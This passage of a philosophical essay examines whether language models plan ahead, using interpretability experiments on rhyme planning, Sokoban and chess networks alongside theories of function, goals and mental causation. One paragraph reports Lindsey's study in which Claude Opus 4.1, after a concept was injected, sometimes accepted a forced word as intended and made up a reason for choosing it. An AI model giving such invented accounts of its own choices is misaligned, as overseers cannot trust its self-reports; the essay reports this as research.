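Another approach is to look at how a system responds to obstacles and ignore its inner state. Braithwaite and Nagel looked for plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points) and persistence (getting back on course after a disturbance). The biologist Daniel McShea has revived both terms. He thinks something larger than the system usually guides it, as a food gradient in the water guides a bacterium.

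This suggests a test for a planned rhyme. Haiku's original line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Nainani and colleagues recount that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit". That experiment removed the target word. Another could block the route to it by leaving the model's state at the line break unchanged, writing "His hunger was a powerful" into the text, and letting the model continue. The forced words lead more naturally to "habit" than to "rabbit".

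| What the model writes next | Result |
|---|---|
| "force in so small a rabbit" | It finds another route to the same word |
| "habit" | It changes the word but keeps the rhyme |
| "need" | It loses both |

The first result wouldn't be enough by itself, because a line about a carrot makes rabbits likely anyway. The researchers would also have to repeat the run with "rabbit" suppressed at the line break. If $x$ stands for the forced words, $s$ for the original state and $s_0$ for the state without "rabbit", the relevant quantity is

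$$P(\text{rabbit} \mid s, x) - P(\text{rabbit} \mid s_0, x)$$

A clearly positive difference for many choices of $x$ would show that the stored word still influences the ending when $x$ blocks the easiest way to reach it. To show that the model steers back toward "rabbit", we would also need to check that the new words after $x$ make "rabbit" more likely. A switch to "habit" wouldn't prove that the state was only a forecast, since a system with a goal can also change its plan when circumstances change.

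No published experiment seems to have tested a planned rhyme in exactly this way, but several come close. The table compares three of them with a similar test in Sokoban.

| System | Obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen-3 models, naming a profession or object | The wrong article before the noun | Even the best models wrote the intended noun only 30–40% of the time, compared with over 80% after the right article |
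| Qwen-3 models, completing a couplet | An opening written while researchers steered toward another rhyme | With steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% from the original openings |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, completing a poem | A word injected at the line break, which usually came out as the first word of the new line | The injection did not redirect the rhyme |
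| Sokoban network | A wall across the planned route | The network planned a way around it |

The first two results come from experiments that Hanna and Ameisen ran for other purposes. These results suggest that the models switched to a different noun fairly easily but kept the rhyme sound more often than not. The comparison is loose, because a wrong article rules out the noun grammatically, while an unhelpful opening only makes the rhyme harder to reach. The first line was also still in the models' input, and they usually found the rhyme by referring back to it near the end. In McShea's terms, the first line could guide them as the gradient guides the bacterium, whether or not they had stored a target.

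Jacopin's experiment is the closest in form because it put an unplanned word into the line. Llama began 470 of 540 lines with the injected word, compared with 1 of 540 without steering, and the effect in Gemma was even stronger. But these models often missed the expected rhyme without interference, so they had little rhyming success to preserve. The steering was also applied at the line break, which may have disturbed whatever the model had stored there. Writing the word directly into the text would avoid this problem.

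A milder disturbance occurs whenever the program around a model picks a less likely token by chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared the effects of their steering with those of such chance picks. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering the rhyme changed the words leading up to it no more than chance picks did, but in models with 8 and 14 billion, it changed them more. Measuring how often a model still reaches its rhyme after chance picks would be an easy version of the blocked-route test.

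The clearest result comes from the Sokoban network, although it is based on a handful of hand-made levels. That result shows persistence, and the network's success on thousands of new levels shows plasticity. With this network, the researchers could also watch the represented route change.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models would accept a word forced on them as their own. He showed models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of the word into the model's activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept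 after the answer had no similar effect.

This partly resembles Anscombe's mistake of performance. The model compares the word with an earlier internal state and, when the two don't match, treats the word as the error. But a model that had only predicted a different word could also disown "bread" because it was unexpected. The experiment shows that the earlier state affects whether the model disowns the word, but it doesn't distinguish intending a word from expecting it. The model also had no chance to return to the word it would have produced.

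### Goals and interpreters

In the blocked-route test, a model that switches from "rabbit" to "habit" has abandoned its target if the target was the word "rabbit", but not if it was a rhyme. So whether the model kept its goal may depend on how we describe the goal. Some philosophers think this is true of goals generally. Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can expect it to take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win, without knowing anything about its program. For Dennett, if this strategy works reliably, there is no further fact about whether the system really has the goal.

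Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Much of their argument concerns a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal. In a maze with no cheese, no path is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random both score zero. As in Scheffler's example of the empty mousehole, the thing being sought is absent.

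Rajcic and Søgaard's more general objection is that behavior doesn't settle how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese right now. Each description fits what it did, and testing one leaves others open. They think measurements show how well a system fits a chosen model of agency, rather than a property the system has by itself.

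They also doubt that examining a system's internals will reveal its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. In one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its parameters did no better than chance.

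This is weak evidence against the experiments on planning. The small networks only sorted data points and had no later action to represent. The classifier also had to find a single code for a task across separately trained networks, whereas a patching experiment only has to find what a state does in one network, even if another network might plan differently. In Sokoban, researchers did find the same kinds of route-building weights in several separately trained networks.

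Internal interventions also reveal differences that are easy to miss from behaviour alone. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B can both write rhyming couplets, so an interpreter might attribute the same plan to both, but Ma and Rui's patching showed a difference between them at the line break. Similarly, someone who saw the chess network choose a quiet move in one of the forgotten puzzles might conclude that it had never found the mate.

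Velleman makes a related reply to Dennett, who regards the self in the robot's story as a useful fiction. If the robot goes to the library partly because its story includes going there, the story helps cause the behaviour that it helps us interpret. Similarly, the state for "rabbit" affects the line whether or not anyone is interpreting it, whereas an interpreter's description of a thermostat has no effect on the thermostat.

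Interventions can also help clarify how to describe a goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that a goal determines which differences matter to an agent. If you only want to reach the park, all routes there are equivalent, but if you also want coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate group. In the rhyme example, researchers can look for word changes that make no difference to the model. If it finishes its line as readily with "hare" as with "rabbit", its target is probably an animal. If it finishes readily with "habit" but not with "hare", its target is more likely to be a sound. Researchers can set up these contrasts by changing the stored state, even in situations that would never arise in ordinary text.

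No finite set of contrasts rules out every rival description, however, and the interpreter has to choose which contrasts to try. Failing to find a stored target also doesn't show that a system lacks a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task, which they take to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. A model that reliably finds a rhyme by looking back at the first line may be a similar case.

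Interventions also don't settle the direction of fit, meaning whether the state is a goal or a prediction. Replacing "rabbit" with "green" at the line break would change the ending whether the state is there to produce the last word or only to forecast it, with later layers happening to turn the forecast into text. Millikan's way to decide between these is to ask which past effects explain why the network has such states.

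## What the representation is for: purposes from training

Many philosophers of biology use an organ's past effects to distinguish what it is for from what it merely does. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. The sound can help a doctor diagnose an illness, but the heart is for pumping. Under Larry Wright's 1973 formula, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Thumping is a result of the heart's being there, but it isn't why the heart is there.

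Pumping meets both conditions, but the heart's sound meets only the second, since no animal has a heart because of that sound. The "because" in the first condition refers to the past, not the future. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce.

The formula also assigns functions to things that seem to have none. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) cites a well-known counterexample, a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people isn't what the leak is for. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories that exclude such cases by requiring a history of selection. These theories define a trait's *selected function* as the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of it. They also explain how a trait can malfunction, since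 a heart too diseased to pump is still for pumping because of what earlier hearts did.

A heart has a purpose even though it represents nothing, so a purpose of this kind doesn't depend on representational content. If the approach applies to neural networks, the purpose of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal state for "rabbit" depends on why training produced it.

### How a later word shapes an earlier state

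Next-word training changes a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts existing text. Suppose that the second line of a couplet is just "A hungry rabbit", with one token per word. The model predicts "A" at the line break, "hungry" at "A", and "rabbit" at "hungry". The loss on each word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and training tries to reduce the total:

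$$L = \ell_{\text{A}} + \ell_{\text{hungry}} + \ell_{\text{rabbit}}$$

Let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be the activations at the line break, "A" and "hungry", all at the same middle layer. Because attention reaches only backwards, $h_1$ can affect all three losses, $h_2$ can affect the last two, and $h_3$ can affect only the loss on "rabbit". The training procedure calculates the *gradient*, which describes how the total loss would respond to a small change in each activation:

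$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{A}}}{\partial h_1} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{hungry}}}{\partial h_1} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{rabbit}}}{\partial h_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_2} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{hungry}}}{\partial h_2} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{rabbit}}}{\partial h_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_3} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{rabbit}}}{\partial h_3}$$

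It then works back to the parameters that produced these activations and moves them in the direction that lowers the loss.

Now let $a$ be the strength of a "rabbit" direction in $h_1$. Imagine that increasing $a$ slightly raises the loss on "A" at a rate of 0.1, leaves the loss on "hungry" unchanged, and lowers the loss on "rabbit" at a rate of 0.5. The rates add up to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 0.1 + 0 - 0.5 = -0.4$$

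The total is negative, so training strengthens the direction, even though this makes the next word harder to predict. The next time the model reads a similar first line, it will represent "rabbit" a little more strongly at the line break.

Every cause in this process comes before its effect. The training text already contained the word "rabbit", the procedure calculated the loss after the forward pass, and the correction affected only later passes. After many such corrections, a model may have a state at the line break because similar states helped it predict the ends of lines earlier in training, which fits Wright's formula.

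In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) divide the gradient at each position in the same way, into a term for the immediate prediction and terms for all later ones. They suspected that the two compete, since the same activations have to serve both. To test this, they inserted an extra token after every word and had the model predict from there, leaving the word's own activations mainly for later use. In their largest models, with about 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A version with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410. Most of the gain came from the extra computation, but separating the roles lowered the loss further at every size they tried.

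### Stored for later or useful by accident

A network's internal state can help predict a later word even if training didn't shape it for that purpose. Similarly, noses hold up glasses because people made glasses to fit noses. A network might compute something because it helps predict the next word, and later positions might then learn to use it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this *breadcrumbs*. They contrast it with *pre-caching*, in which the network computes something for later use even though it doesn't help with the present prediction.

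To tell them apart, they devised *myopic training*, which removes the later terms from the gradient. In the example above, only the loss on "A" would then shape $h_1$. The model could still learn to read $h_1$ when predicting "rabbit", but training would no longer adjust $h_1$ to help with that prediction. If myopic training makes a model worse, the difference measures how much pre-caching helped.

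Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task where storing results should help. At step $n$, a small network reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, and has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \end{cases}$$

Computing the sine of $10x_n$ at step $n$ doesn't help with that step, but it saves a lot of work if the switch comes on during the next ten steps. Ordinary networks learned to do this, and probes detected the sine in their activations after the first layer. When the switch was on in only 1% of steps, the ordinary network's error was 0.096 and the myopic network's was 1.10. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26.

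Because the switch is on so rarely, about 90% of the stored sines never contribute to an answer. Contributing to one can still be their function, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg even though most never do.

Pre-caching mattered much less in models trained on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model, on 64-token passages. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could use no information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from using those positions. This result favours the breadcrumbs explanation. But when the researchers continued training existing Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap in loss between myopic and ordinary training generally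 grew with model size.

These figures are averages over all the words in a text. Line breaks before a rhyme make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model could pre-cache its rhymes without much effect on the average. A more direct test would be to take a model that uses its state at the line break, such as Gemma-3-27B, continue its training myopically, and check whether patching the line break still redirects the rhyme.

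Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training raised loss much more in tiny models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29. Part of the difference may be due to the method, since their version also seems to stop later losses from training the steps that prepare an earlier state for attention. Wu and colleagues allowed that training.

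Rofin and colleagues identified another way for a state to arise, which they call *circuit sharing*. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that training strengthened because it helps at one position will also run at others, where it may do nothing useful. Similarly, men have nipples because both sexes develop from largely the same plan.

To measure these influences, they trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then repeated the training run with the same data in the same order to estimate how much each part of the gradient had contributed to each feature. The network also represented squares that had no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than the others. The immediate prediction made no detectable contribution to the features for those squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and circuit sharing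 probably contributed more, so a state that looks like preparation may partly be a by-product of circuit sharing.

Retraining a large model this way would take too much compute, so the researchers removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on the next word and on later words. Features with an unusually large effect on later words often concerned code or other formal structure. This fits the sorting program in which the same model seemed to write a comma to make room for a later "1". But simple decoders that predicted words up to five tokens further ahead relied more on features that mainly affected the next word. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ordinary look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs. That conclusion may not hold for larger models, since Gemma 2 2B also failed Jacopin's tests for a planned rhyme.

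They call their approach developmental and contrast it with the usual "teleological" one, which explains a feature by its role in the finished network. On Wright's account, the two approaches belong together, because whether a feature is there for the sake of its role depends on how it developed.

### What the network learns from

Different kinds of training give a represented future different ways to be useful.

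| Training | What corrects the network | Whether its outputs affect its later inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy | The moves that a search favoured | Indirectly, because the network guides the search that plays the training games |
| Next-word prediction | The word that comes next in existing text | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward for a sequence of its own actions | Yes |

As Sandmann and colleagues explain, Leela's training games come from self-play, in which a network guides a search and the search chooses the moves. If the search visits move $a$ a total of $N(a)$ times, training fits the network's probabilities $p(a)$ by reducing

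$$-\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}\,\log p(a)$$

The search tends to visit moves more often when they lead to good positions, so the training target for the current move reflects what may follow. The network's value head learns from a separate target, the result of the game.

Training on one board position corrects the network's move probabilities only for that position. A state that represents the rook's later move to h4 can therefore persist because it helps the network choose the current knight move, but not because it brings about the rook move. Its selected function, if it has one, is to get the current move right. In the forgotten puzzles, such a state fails to perform its function, much as a healthy heart fails to supply an organ when an artery is blocked. The caution that overrides it presumably has a selected function too.

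*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a puzzle to demonstrate a weakness of next-word training. Several paths lead out from a central point, and a network has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. The network reads all the links in random order. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because the network can find each later step by looking up the link from the previous point. During training, it always receives the correct earlier steps (*teacher forcing*), so it soon learns this lookup and predicts the later steps almost perfectly. Those steps then provide almost no training signal for learning the first one. Similarly, in the couplet, once the loss on "rabbit" is close to zero whatever the network represents at the line break, the gradient from that loss to the line break is also close to zero.

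The remaining signal comes from the first step, but the network can reliably get that step right only if it has worked out the whole path. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on up to 200,000 examples until the networks fit the examples perfectly. On new examples, the networks did no better than picking a path at random, which is correct about 20% of the time with five paths. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that errors can then spread, because in use the network continues from its own first step instead of a correct one.

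The same networks, even small ones trained from scratch, solved the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, which didn't require looking ahead. Replacing the correct earlier steps with uninformative symbols made the task too hard in most cases, but on some of the easier puzzles it let the networks learn to find the right path. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) explains mathematically how a related remedy, a loss on a token further ahead, can train a simplified transformer to plan when next-word training cannot.

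Verse resembles the puzzle in some respects. By the time a model has to predict "rabbit", it has already read "grab it" and the words the poet chose to set up the ending. A plan at the line break adds little to these clues, which may help explain why so many open models improvise. The words before the rhyme are harder to predict. When the model reaches "like", the text hasn't revealed the ending, so representing "rabbit" could help. The pressure to plan may therefore come mostly from having to predict these earlier words.

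The puzzle was designed to make planning hard to learn, so it doesn't show that next-word training can never produce planning. Maar et al. and Nainani et al. both found signs of planning in base models.

In reinforcement learning, a network has to deal with the results of its own choices. If the Sokoban network pushes a box into a corner, it faces a lost level for the rest of the game. Butlin illustrates how credit for a later success reaches earlier choices with an algorithm called Q-learning, which estimates the total reward $Q(s,a)$ that will follow action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it moves this estimate in the direction of the error

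$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing now but leads to a situation worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a current estimate of 2, the error is $0 + 9 - 2 = 7$, so the estimate goes up. Repeating this passes credit back to still earlier actions. The Sokoban network learned by a different rule, but it too received credit for rewards that came later.

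### Functions without goals

Butlin thinks that training gives networks functions, but that only some kinds of training give them goals. A heart has a function but no goals, and he says the same of AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs. AlexNet learned the correct label for each image separately, and its answers did not affect which image came next. A system that learns by reinforcement, however, comes to act in certain ways because those actions led to reward later in the same episode. Butlin thinks this history makes it an agent with goals. He builds on Fred Dretske's view that learning puts an internal state in control of behaviour because of what the state indicates.

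By this standard, a language model trained only on existing text has no goals. Its predictions never change the text that comes next during training, so it can't learn to write one word for the sake of a later one. If Butlin is right, a base model that writes "an" before "accountant" doesn't do so in order to write "accountant", even if an internal representation of the noun caused it to choose the article.

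His argument also helps settle whether the state for "rabbit" is more like a forecast or an intention. In next-word training, the model predicts words that someone else wrote, so training can only have strengthened the state for helping with those predictions, not for making the model *write* "rabbit". On a selected-function account, this gives the state the function of a forecast. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and the reward depends on what it writes. If readers reward good rhymes, training can strengthen a state because it brought one about, and the state can then have the function of an intention.

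Developers commonly train language models first on text and then with reinforcement learning, so a state that began as a forecast could later acquire a directive function. Biologists know of similar cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists treat a trait's initial spread separately from its maintenance. Nobody has traced this history for Haiku's rabbit state, so its function remains uncertain even if the account is correct.

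Butlin does not intend his account to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system could qualify as an agent through reinforcement without representing any future outcome. Even if a model has goals in his sense, the word it plans to write need not be one of them.

### Adjusting one network

Natural selection works on populations, in which animals whose hearts pump better leave more offspring. Next-word training instead adjusts a single network, calculating how small changes to it would affect the loss without running the changed versions. One could object that this is not selection, so it can't confer selected functions.

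Butlin acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect but thinks the two processes share the important feature. In both, traits persist or change because of the feedback that their effects produce. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. The gas leak also persists because of its effects, so Butlin has to explain why training creates functions when the leak's persistence does not. He answers that learning, like natural selection, can build up complex adaptations that produce their results reliably. He adds that learning itself always has a function, which it gets from evolution or from a designer.

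That last point is a problem for anyone trying to explain purpose without presupposing it. If training confers functions only because engineers want low loss, the explanation depends on the engineers' purposes. It is better to rely on the feedback alone, even though this may mean accepting some functions that seem odd.

### Low loss or rhyme

Another objection is that every state that training strengthens tends to lower the loss, so perhaps that is the only function any of them has. But organs all evolved because they helped animals reproduce, and we still say that hearts are for pumping and lungs are for breathing, because that is how each helped. Likewise, one state may lower the loss by tracking a rhyme and another by tracking grammar.

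It is harder to decide whether a state is for producing a rhyme or for predicting the next word correctly. In rhyming verse, the correct word is usually the rhyme, so a state that does one usually does the other. The two functions differ where a poet breaks the rhyme scheme, because a state that always produced a rhyme would raise the loss there. Over a large body of text, next-word training would therefore favour a state that predicts rhymes where poets use them. Reinforcement from readers who like rhymes could instead favour a state that produces them everywhere. But no training history covers every case, so some different descriptions of the function will probably fit that history equally well.

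### A network with no past

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" would walk and talk as Davidson did, but his heart would have no evolutionary history, so on a selected-function account, pumping blood would not be its function. Butlin similarly accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, because he would have learned nothing.

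The parallel for a network would be a random number generator that happened to output exactly Haiku's parameters. The resulting model would write "like a starving rabbit" and respond to every intervention just as Haiku does, but its state for "rabbit" would have no purpose. The same state in an ordinary copy of Haiku does have a purpose, because the copy's parameters come from the trained original, much as a child's heart comes from a line of earlier hearts.

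Many people find this verdict hard to accept, but how much that counts against the account depends on what the account is meant to explain. Millikan observes that many writers on function try to analyse what phrases such as "in order to" currently mean, and Swampman is a problem for them if most people would say that his heart is for pumping. Her own aim was to say what functions are, and such a theory can correct ordinary usage.

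The example also separates the question of why the model wrote "like a" at that point in the couplet from the question of why models like it have such states. The first is about the state at the line break, and its answer is the same for Haiku and its accidental twin. The second is about training, so the answer differs between them.

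## Whether the plan does causal work beyond the activations that carry it

A selected function may explain why a network has a certain state, but on each run the network computes its next word from numbers. It would write the same line if nobody had called some of those numbers a plan. The plan may therefore seem to have no causal effect beyond that of the numbers.

People who think the plan adds something causally to the activations may mean different things. One claim is that what the state represents matters, and not only its numerical values. Another is that the plan, described as a plan, causes the line alongside the individual activations. A more ambitious claim is that the plan acts downward on the activations that make it up. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

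### What triggers a word and what wired the network

The philosopher Fred Dretske compared thoughts with coins in a vending machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that a coin is a genuine quarter only if it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds to its physical features and accepts a good counterfeit just as readily. If what an internal state stands for also depends on the state's history, it is hard to see how what it stands for could affect what the system does.

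Dretske answered in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with the thermostat in his house. When the temperature drops below 68°F, the drop is the *triggering cause* that turns on the heater. The *structuring cause* is whatever arranged for such a drop to turn on the heater rather than the washing machine, in this case the person who wired the thermostat. Dretske thought that learning can connect an internal state to a movement because of what the state indicates about the world. The state's physical form then triggers the movement, but what it indicated helps explain why it has that effect.

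In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the activations at the line break trigger "like a", and they promote comparisons because of training. If training strengthened this link because similar activations had accompanied lines ending in "rabbit", then what those activations indicated helped to shape the network's connections and was a structuring cause. A copy of Haiku that arose by chance, without training, would have the same triggering causes but no structuring cause of this kind.

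The difficulty is that a plan concerns something that hasn't happened. On Dretske's definition, a state $S$ indicates that $s$ is $F$ only if, given certain background conditions,

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid S) = 1$$

Nothing can indicate what isn't the case. When Haiku reaches the line break, "rabbit" is still several words away, and the model may never write it. Even if the state at the line break made that ending certain, it would do so by helping to produce the word. The state would then indicate the word only because it had this power, so the fact that it indicated the word can't explain why training gave it the power.

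Relaxing the definition to require only that the state make the ending more likely would give most states far too many contents, since almost anything in the present is some evidence about the future. If we said instead that the state indicates the carrot and the "it" sound in the first line, which the model has already read, the state would be a memory of that line, and its connection with the ending would still need explaining.

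A better solution appeals to earlier outcomes of the same type. The "rabbit" that Haiku is about to write doesn't exist yet, but the training text contained many finished lines, and the state could have correlated with their endings before it had any role in writing new ones. Dretske's account of desire is similar. According to Ludwig, Dretske identified a desire for an outcome with that outcome's tendency to strengthen the link that produced a movement when the outcome follows that movement. The desire is for the type of outcome that strengthens links, so no state has to indicate a future event. This account would suit a network trained with rewards for good rhymes.

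Ludwig's deeper objection is that, on Dretske's account, a state gets its content by coming to control behaviour, so that content can't explain why the state came to control behaviour. The earlier correlation explains that, and it held before the state represented anything. Ludwig also points out that if you learned someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still cite his reasons to explain what he did. This suggests that ordinary explanations of action don't depend on a history of learning.

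Ludwig also objects that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If I think you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Haiku. When the model completes `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, features for 4 + 5 push it toward writing "9", but because the text also shows that a multiplication follows, the same features feed into the steps that lead to 27. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could fit a state for such a flexible role. Next-word training may do better, because it adjusts a state according to all its effects on later predictions, across contexts. This would answer his worry about flexibility, but not his point that content comes too late to explain the wiring.

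So there is a reasonable case that earlier rhymes helped give the state its present effects. But that case is about how the network developed, and it doesn't settle whether the plan causes anything when the model writes a new line.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known reason to think that it doesn't. He was concerned with minds and brains, but his *exclusion argument* is easy to adapt:

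1. A plan is not identical to any exact set of activations, because a different set could carry the same plan.
2. Everything the network outputs has a sufficient cause in its input, parameters and activations.
3. Outputs don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the plan is not a cause of what the network outputs.

The first premise is a version of the idea that people, octopuses and perhaps aliens could all feel pain, although their nervous systems differ. One could reject it and say that each plan is identical to the activations that carry it on that occasion, so it causes whatever they cause. But then the "rabbit" plans in two poems would be two different things, and we would still want to know what they have in common that makes both lines end in "rabbit".

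Philosophers dispute the second premise when it concerns the physical world as a whole. For the network's probabilities, however, it follows from the way the program works. (The choice of a token may also depend on a random number, but this gives the plan no extra role.)

The third premise is the weakest. A plan and its activations aren't independent, since fixing the activations also fixes the plan. Both can therefore be sufficient causes of every word a model writes without the remarkable coincidence that two independent causes would require. In the same way, when a man steps on your toe, he and his foot both hurt you.

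The argument also applies more widely than most people who use it would want. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it threatens every property that different physical systems can share, including those that biologists and geologists study. Activations are such a property too, because they are numbers that different chips can store as different electrical states. If activations exclude the plan as a cause, electrical states should exclude activations as causes, and the experiments would not have found any causes.

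Some philosophers conclude that Kim's argument must be mistaken, while others reply that we still need to know *how* such properties can be causes. Raatikainen (2018) argues that neither the argument nor its premises fit well with any systematic theory of causation. The answer depends largely on what counts as a cause. The exact activations are sufficient for the output, but a sufficient condition can include many details that made no difference to the result.

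### A cause that matches its effect

Stephen Yablo's "Mental Causation" (1992) describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo thinks the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause because it is *proportional* to the effect, meaning that it includes enough to produce the peck and leaves out what the peck didn't need.

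Suppose now that $h$ is the exact activation at Haiku's line break, and that $A$ is the set of all activations that would stand for "rabbit" there. If nearly every member of $A$ leads to a line ending in "rabbit", and few activations outside it do, then the cause that matches the ending is

$$h \in A$$

and not the particular value of $h$. In other words, the cause is the plan.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives another reason to prefer the plan. On his *interventionist* account, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, provided the change doesn't affect the second by some other route. Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a related idea in a 2009 paper on the exclusion argument. In their account, a condition makes a difference to an effect if the effect would occur with the condition but not without it.

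| Possible cause | If present, does the line end in "rabbit"? | If absent, does it end differently? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact activations | Yes | Probably not, since slightly different ones would do |
| A plan for "rabbit" | Usually | Usually |
| A plan for some word that rhymes with "grab it" | Not reliably, since it could end in "habit" | Usually |

By this standard, the plan makes a difference to the ending but the exact activations don't. This reverses the exclusion argument, because the plan is then the cause and the exact activations are excluded.

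When researchers injected the same planned word into different poems, most of the lines ended on that word, even though the rest of the activation at the line break differed from poem to poem. This suggests that many activation patterns can carry the same plan. When a line ended on a different word, something in the context or the intervention prevented the usual effect. Small random changes to an unaltered activation would test more directly whether its exact values matter.

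Whether proportionality favors the plan or the activations also depends on which effect we want to explain. If we ask why the line rhymes, a plan for "rabbit" is too specific, since "habit" would have rhymed too. If we ask why "rabbit" had a probability of, say, exactly 41.37%, we need the full set of activations. It would also be odd to say that scarlet had no part in making the pigeon peck. A milder version of proportionality is more plausible, in which the plan and the activations are both causes but the plan better explains the ending.

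This reasoning becomes empty if $A$ is defined as the activations that lead to "rabbit", because saying that the plan caused the ending would then mean only that whatever produces "rabbit" produces "rabbit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for theories that define mental states by their effects. In Haiku, researchers can partly avoid it by identifying the feature from the texts that activate it before testing how it affects a couplet.

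Another objection is that nobody can change the plan while holding its activations fixed, so an experiment can't isolate the plan's own contribution. A natural reply is that experimenters only have to hold rival causes fixed, and the activations that carry a plan aren't its rivals. You can't turn a scarlet triangle green while keeping it scarlet, but you can still test whether its being red made the pigeon peck. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a robust debate over whether interventionists are entitled to reject Kim's principle.

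### Testing a description of the network

Even if plans can be causes, a particular account of a plan may be false. *Causal abstraction* is a formal test of whether a simple causal description matches what happens inside a more complex system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to explain what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

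Suppose the simple description, $H$, says that the first line determines a planned word, which then determines the rest of the second line. The network itself is $L$. We need a translation $\tau$ from the network's activations into the terms of $H$, and another, $\omega$, from interventions on the network into interventions on $H$. For every intervention $i$ that we count, the description should satisfy

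$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

For example, we could replace the state at the line break with one from a couplet where the planned word is "green", run the network and read the new line. We could also change the planned word to "green" in $H$ and work out what should follow. If $H$ is correct, both procedures give the same result.

The translation can match each part of the description to directions in activation space instead of to its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. One way to do this is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers couldn't find sets of neurons that held the results of the within-pair comparisons, but after rotating the activation space they found each result along its own directions.

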